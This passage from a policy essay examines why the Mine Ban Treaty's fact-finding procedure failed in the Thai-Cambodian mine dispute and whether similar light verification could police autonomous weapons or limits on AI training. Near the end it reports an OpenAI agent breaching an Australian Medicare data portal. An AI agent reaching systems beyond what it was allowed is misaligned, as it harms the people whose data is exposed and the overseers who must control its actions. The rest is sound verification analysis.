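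Cambodia's seat on the Committee on Cooperative Compliance made matters more awkward. In its *Activities and Priorities for Implementation 2025-2026*, the committee says it aimed, in talks with Cambodia and Thailand, to help both states keep their Article 8 commitment to facilitate compliance "in a supportive and amicable manner". The passage does not assess whether the allegation is credible, although doing so is part of the committee's mandate. Cambodia's membership may be one reason, but the committee writes cautiously about other countries too. The seat could not have blocked a mission, since the committee has no part in authorising one.

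The parties already had an example of how to handle such a conflict of interest. Thailand chaired the committee on mine clearance in 2025, but the United Kingdom presented the analysis of Cambodia's request for more clearance time in its place. The parties still kept Cambodia on the compliance committee until the end of their 2026 meeting.

It is not entirely clear when the committee first became involved. Its report dates Thailand's initial allegations to 23 July but the committee's first meetings with the two ambassadors to 20 July. Since 20 July was a Sunday, it seems likely to be a misprint for a later date. An early meeting about the first explosion is still possible, because Thailand was complaining publicly before its formal letters. *Thailand Pursues UN Action Against Cambodia Over Landmines* (Wong, 2025) reported the army chief's concerns on 21 July. The date of the second round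 of meetings, 22 August, fits the other records.

### Sixteen months without a mission

The parties discussed compliance again at their informal meetings in June 2026. Human Rights Watch took no position on who was responsible. It asked the two governments to investigate together, with neutral third parties as appropriate, and to establish first whether anti-personnel mines were in circulation along the border. Cambodia's ambassador reaffirmed his country's commitment to the treaty, according to The Star's *Cambodia reiterates support for mine ban treaty* (2026).

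Relations improved little over the summer. In September Thailand's foreign minister told mediators in Singapore that Cambodia was spreading "unfounded accusations" against Thailand at international forums (CNA, *Cambodia 'playing the victim', Thailand tells global mediators*, 2026). Cambodia had been making a similar complaint about Thailand's use of the mine treaty since the previous December.

Cambodia responded to Thailand's accusations on 3 December 2026 in Geneva, at the parties' Twenty-Third Meeting, which was scheduled for 30 November to 4 December. According to a Khmer-language report, CEN's *កម្ពុជា បដិសេធការចោទប្រកាន់ដដែលៗរបស់ថៃ* (2026), Cambodia said that it had used no anti-personnel mines since joining the treaty, and that Thailand was acting as accuser, investigator and judge. It pointed out that the Landmine Monitor, which Thailand had cited, did not identify who laid the mines.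 It also said it was ready to cooperate with a joint inquiry involving ASEAN observers and independent experts, or with any fact-finding mission under Article 8.

So the parties had not authorised a mission by then, more than sixteen months after Thailand's first request. CEN published its account on 4 December, the meeting's last scheduled day, and did not mention a decision to send one.

Cambodia's offer has some value but falls short of an invitation. Cambodia could have invited a mission at any time since July 2025. It now argues that nearly a year or more of exclusive Thai control may have damaged the evidence. That is plausible, but any damage would be partly the result of Cambodia's own choice, because an early invitation would have brought in independent experts while the evidence was fresh.

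The fighting also exposed a gap in the procedure. Article 8 obliges the accused state to open the areas under its control, apparently on the assumption that the evidence will be there. The mines exploded on ground that Thai forces hold, while the depots, orders and soldiers that might connect them to Cambodia are on the Cambodian side. The Thai delegation told the 2025 meeting that the drafters did not have in mind one party laying mines on another's territory. A mission would need both governments to let it in, and both would have reason to worry about its report. If the experts named the place where a mine exploded, they might seem to be deciding whose land it was. Cambodia says that Thai troops are illegally occupying parts of its territory and keeping more than 20,000 people from their homes.

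ASEAN's observers had a practical advantage over an Article 8 mission because they were already at the border and needed no vote in Geneva, but they lacked the mission's right to enter Cambodian installations and interview people there. An inquiry that combined the observers' presence with that right might have a reasonable chance of dating the mines and a smaller chance of showing who laid them. The chances would have been better in August 2025, when four explosions were recent and the ceasefire was still holding.

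## Whether autonomous-weapons or AI agreements could work the same way

The argument for copying the mine treaty rests on four premises:

1. Most parties kept the landmine ban although nobody inspected them.
2. Stigma, annual reports and outside monitors persuaded them to keep it.
3. Governments and campaigners can build the same pressures around AI.
4. Governments that wait for perfect verification will have no agreement at all.

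The landmine record supports the claim that most parties complied. It is much weaker evidence that stigma, reports and monitors were the reason.

The warning about waiting is partly right. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) criticises a "ban or bust" debate in which only a binding treaty counts as success. Its author, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that some policymakers value even non-binding declarations because these can influence behaviour and prepare the ground for later law. But that is a reason to accept imperfect verification, not to go without it. The negotiators of 1997 could do without inspectors partly because a state would have gained so little from a secret breach. Whether the same is true of AI depends on what the agreement would limit.

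### What campaigners ask for

The leading campaigners against autonomous weapons admire the mine ban, but they want verification, which it lacks. Docherty, in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), a briefing for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asks for "rigorous verification measures" along with reporting requirements that would help independent monitors, cooperative compliance, regular meetings of the parties, and national laws with criminal penalties.

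Later that year Docherty was the lead writer of Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, with students at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report again recommends reporting, verification and compliance mechanisms. It treats the details as "beyond the scope of this report" but points to ample precedent in older treaties. Only some of those treaties provide for inspectors, so a drafter would still have to choose whether to include them.

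Human Rights Watch and the clinic rely on the mine ban mainly for two other points. They argue that a clear prohibition creates a stigma that can restrain even governments and armed groups outside the treaty, and that the mine ban was already a rule about human control. It forbids mines that the victim sets off and allows those that a soldier detonates remotely after looking at the target.

More recent advocacy has concentrated on getting negotiations started. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement but does not discuss how anyone would check compliance. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed two substantive additions to the draft rules, neither of which concerned verification. One would ban autonomous weapons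 triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, which is the mine treaty's wording. Campaigners may reasonably want to settle what the rules forbid before they argue about how to check compliance.

### The same drone can attack either way

Some mines have both a lawful and an unlawful use. A soldier can fire a Claymore mine by command, which the treaty allows, or rig it to a tripwire, which the treaty forbids. A deminer can find and photograph the tripwire, but an armed drone may need only different software to switch from remote control to choosing its own targets.

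Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that switching a weapon from remote control to autonomous attack could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts who want limits on military robots. Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces would probably refuse to let inspectors read the control software. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. Altmann therefore considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

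Much of what made the Landmine Monitor effective would not work for autonomous weapons, because a survivor of a drone strike can describe the explosion but usually can't know whether a person chose the target. The wreckage may show what the drone was capable of, but not how it was operating that day. Altmann suggests that outsiders look for indirect clues, such as reactions too fast for a human or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control. Such clues could justify questioning the government, but they would rarely establish whether the weapon had chosen the target itself.

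Gubrud and Altmann proposed to solve this by checking attacks after they happen. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A sealed device of openly published design, which they call a glass box, would store the time and a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from the record. Changing even one bit of the record produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code alone.

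An international organisation would collect the hashes during periodic inspections. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, it could ask for the full record of a particular attack, recalculate the hash and compare the two. A second glass box, on the weapon, would receive the code from the control station and log when the weapon fired, and the command would have to come before the shot. Altmann proposes choosing attacks to check at random or when another party raises a doubt, and expects the checks to be delayed by not much more than a year.

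Gubrud and Altmann's proposal goes well beyond the mine treaty. States would declare the autonomous weapons and programmes they will give up, register all their remotely operated weapons, and admit inspectors to examine the glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann also want a civil society monitor modelled on the one for mines. They regard the mine monitor as that treaty's de facto verification mechanism, but theirs would fill gaps left by the official organisation.

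The scheme looks technically sound for large military drones. Altmann notes that armed forces already record remote attacks routinely and that the extra equipment would cost little by comparison. The case is weaker for cheap drones that armies use up in large numbers, because each would need registering and a state could leave some out. A matching hash also proves only that nobody altered the record after sealing it, not that the operator did more than press a button whenever the computer recommended a target. Jamming could create the opposite problem, where a human chose the target but the drone lost its link before sending its last data. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

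This scheme also doesn't match the rules governments are discussing. Gubrud and Altmann designed it for a rule that a human must decide on every attack. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the government experts who meet under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), would allow some weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. It would forbid their use if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require, and it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A record of who decided on an attack would not show whether a commander could have anticipated its effects, so inspectors would also need test results and the limits set for the mission. The later draft that the ICRC reviewed requires the weapons' operation to be traceable, which might give inspectors a starting point.

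The December 2025 draft provides for less international checking than the mine treaty. It requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may break the laws of war, but it does not require annual reports to other governments or provide for formal requests for clarification or fact-finding missions. It also lets states keep "the minimum quantity necessary" of weapons that cannot be used lawfully, for training and developing countermeasures, which is as loosely worded as the mine treaty's exception for training.

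In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (September 2026), Human Rights Watch judged the experts' final text a sufficient basis for negotiations. On 21 November, the 128 CCW parties agreed in Geneva to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. CCW decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant to accept binding limits.

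Supporters could leave the reluctant states behind, as the mine campaign did. Stop Killer Robots points out that a majority of CCW parties (at least 65) could call a negotiating conference, and that 66 have said they are ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Some of those 66 might hesitate to override the others. One argument for an early ban is also weaker now. Altmann wrote in 2024 that armies did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets, so they would have little to give up. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots was reporting autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine.

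### Limits on training powerful AI

An agreement might instead limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. In some ways this would be easier to monitor than a mine ban, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a mine workshop. But a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving ordinary customers. Investigators would also have no victims to interview until somebody misused the model or lost control of it, by which time the agreement would have failed.

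The stigma of breaking an AI agreement would probably be weaker too. Campaigners against mines could show the public photographs of people who had lost their legs. A training run that breaks a limit may produce a popular and useful product, and officials may regard it as a national achievement.

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues studied agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, and concluded that an AI agreement would need robust verification. Their companion paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), describes ten ways to detect forbidden training or hidden data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers, need little cooperation from the suspected country. Others require inspections inside data centres or chip factories, or chips that report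 their location and use.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues from the nuclear record that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development need not be harder than problems nuclear arms control has already managed. Governments would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing commercial or military secrets. Baker also recommends that they set up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

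Baker and colleagues followed this with *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six largely independent layers of checks. One consists of security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat who defeats one layer may still be caught by another. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Whistleblowers are the closest equivalent to the Landmine Monitor's local researchers, but they risk their careers or their freedom, and a government can give secret work mainly to people it trusts.

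The Biological Weapons Convention is the main example of how relying on stigma and good faith can fail. It opened for signature in 1972 without an inspectorate. A party that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

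Few weapons carry a stronger stigma than disease, so this is good evidence that stigma alone can fail when a government thinks the military benefit is large and the risk of exposure small. It is weaker evidence that inspections would have worked, because a laboratory can switch between making vaccines and making weapons. Most parties may also have kept their promise. In a mine treaty, that would still do some good, because each country that complies makes its own land safer. But an AI limit could fail if just one of the few countries able to train the most powerful models violated it.

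### What a violator could finish in 73 days

Suppose a government suspects that another has started a forbidden training run, and their agreement copies the mine treaty's Article 8. If the parties use each period in full and the meeting votes for a mission on its opening day, the timetable would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| The accused government replies | 28 days | 28 |
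| The parties vote on a special meeting | 14 days | 42 |
| The meeting opens | 14 days | 56 |
| The mission gives notice and arrives | 72 hours | 59 |
| The mission investigates | 14 days | 73 |

This timeline is optimistic in some respects. It leaves no time for debate, choosing experts or writing the report, and the 72 hours are a minimum. Thailand's request about mines on its border had produced no mission after sixteen months.

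A training run can fit within that period. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the main stage of training its model took less than two months on 2,048 chips. A run that began on the day of the request could finish at about the time the special meeting opened. The model had 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection could copy them in about an hour and a half. Inspectors could still find the data centre, but closing it would not remove the copies. With an autonomous weapon, the accused army would need only enough time to replace the software.

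Shorter deadlines would help, but states would still need a reason to send a fact-finding mission, even one that could arrive within three days. The greater advantage of continuous monitoring is that it could flag a suspected violation during the training run.

### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows why this delay matters more for AI than for mines. Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating, *C* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the probability that they do. If it keeps the gain even when caught, cheating pays when

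*G* > *p* × *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that a government gains 2 by secretly laying mines and loses 10 if caught. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 4, so the government is better off complying. If a forbidden training run brings a useful lead worth 40 and the government loses 50 if caught, the same chance of detection gives an expected loss of only 20, which is too small to deter cheating.

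If others detect cheating early enough to stop it, the cheating government loses the gain as well, so cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*. The table, again using invented numbers, shows how likely detection must be to remove the incentive to cheat.

| Invented example | Gain | Cost if caught | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection needed if others stop the cheat in time |
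|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying mines | 2 | 10 | 20% | 17% |
| AI training for a useful lead | 40 | 50 | 80% | 44% |
| AI training for a decisive lead | 100 | 50 | Even certainty is too little | 67% |

With mines, it hardly matters whether a violation is discovered early or late. With AI, a government that weighed the gain from cheating against the risk would not be deterred from seeking a decisive lead by any amount of evidence gathered afterwards, but it would be deterred by a good chance of being stopped early. The actual gain and risk are unknown, and sceptics about powerful AI would put the gain much lower. If the sceptics are right, something close to the mine treaty might be enough.

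Many governments also keep treaties because their officials respect the law or their voters care. The gain from using mines can rise, as it has for Ukraine and the countries that withdrew from the treaty. Altmann points out that an honest government may cheat because it fears its rival already has. Reliable verification would reduce that fear, but the rival's own annual report probably would not.

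### What reports could still do

Defenders of self-reporting can reply that it gets governments into the habit of disclosing information and gives outsiders a baseline. If countries declared their large data centres and stocks of advanced chips, analysts could compare the lists with satellite images, electricity use and sales records. An undeclared site would be suspicious even before anyone knew what it was used for. This seems the best use for reporting modelled on the mine treaty in an AI agreement, and it fits Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system.

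Self-reporting can prepare for inspection, but it can also let governments put inspection off, and the historical record is mixed on whether stronger checks follow. Nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites until Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, after which governments agreed on wider inspection powers. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged voluntary annual reports since the 1980s, but their negotiations on verification collapsed in 2001.

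AI companies already report on themselves under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The 15-day deadline is much faster than annual reporting, and companies that fail to comply can be fined. But the company itself usually has to notice the incident and decide that it meets the legal definition.

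An incident in Australia shows how much can fall outside such a duty. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have needed part of that time to discover or understand what had happened.

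SB 53 probably would not have informed the Australian government any sooner. Its definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so a minor data breach may not qualify. Reports also go to California's emergency services office, which has no general duty to inform foreign governments. An international agreement could require companies or their governments to notify any affected country within days. Annual reporting, as in the mine treaty, would be far too slow, since a government would have until 30 April 2027 to report a breach that happened in June 2026.
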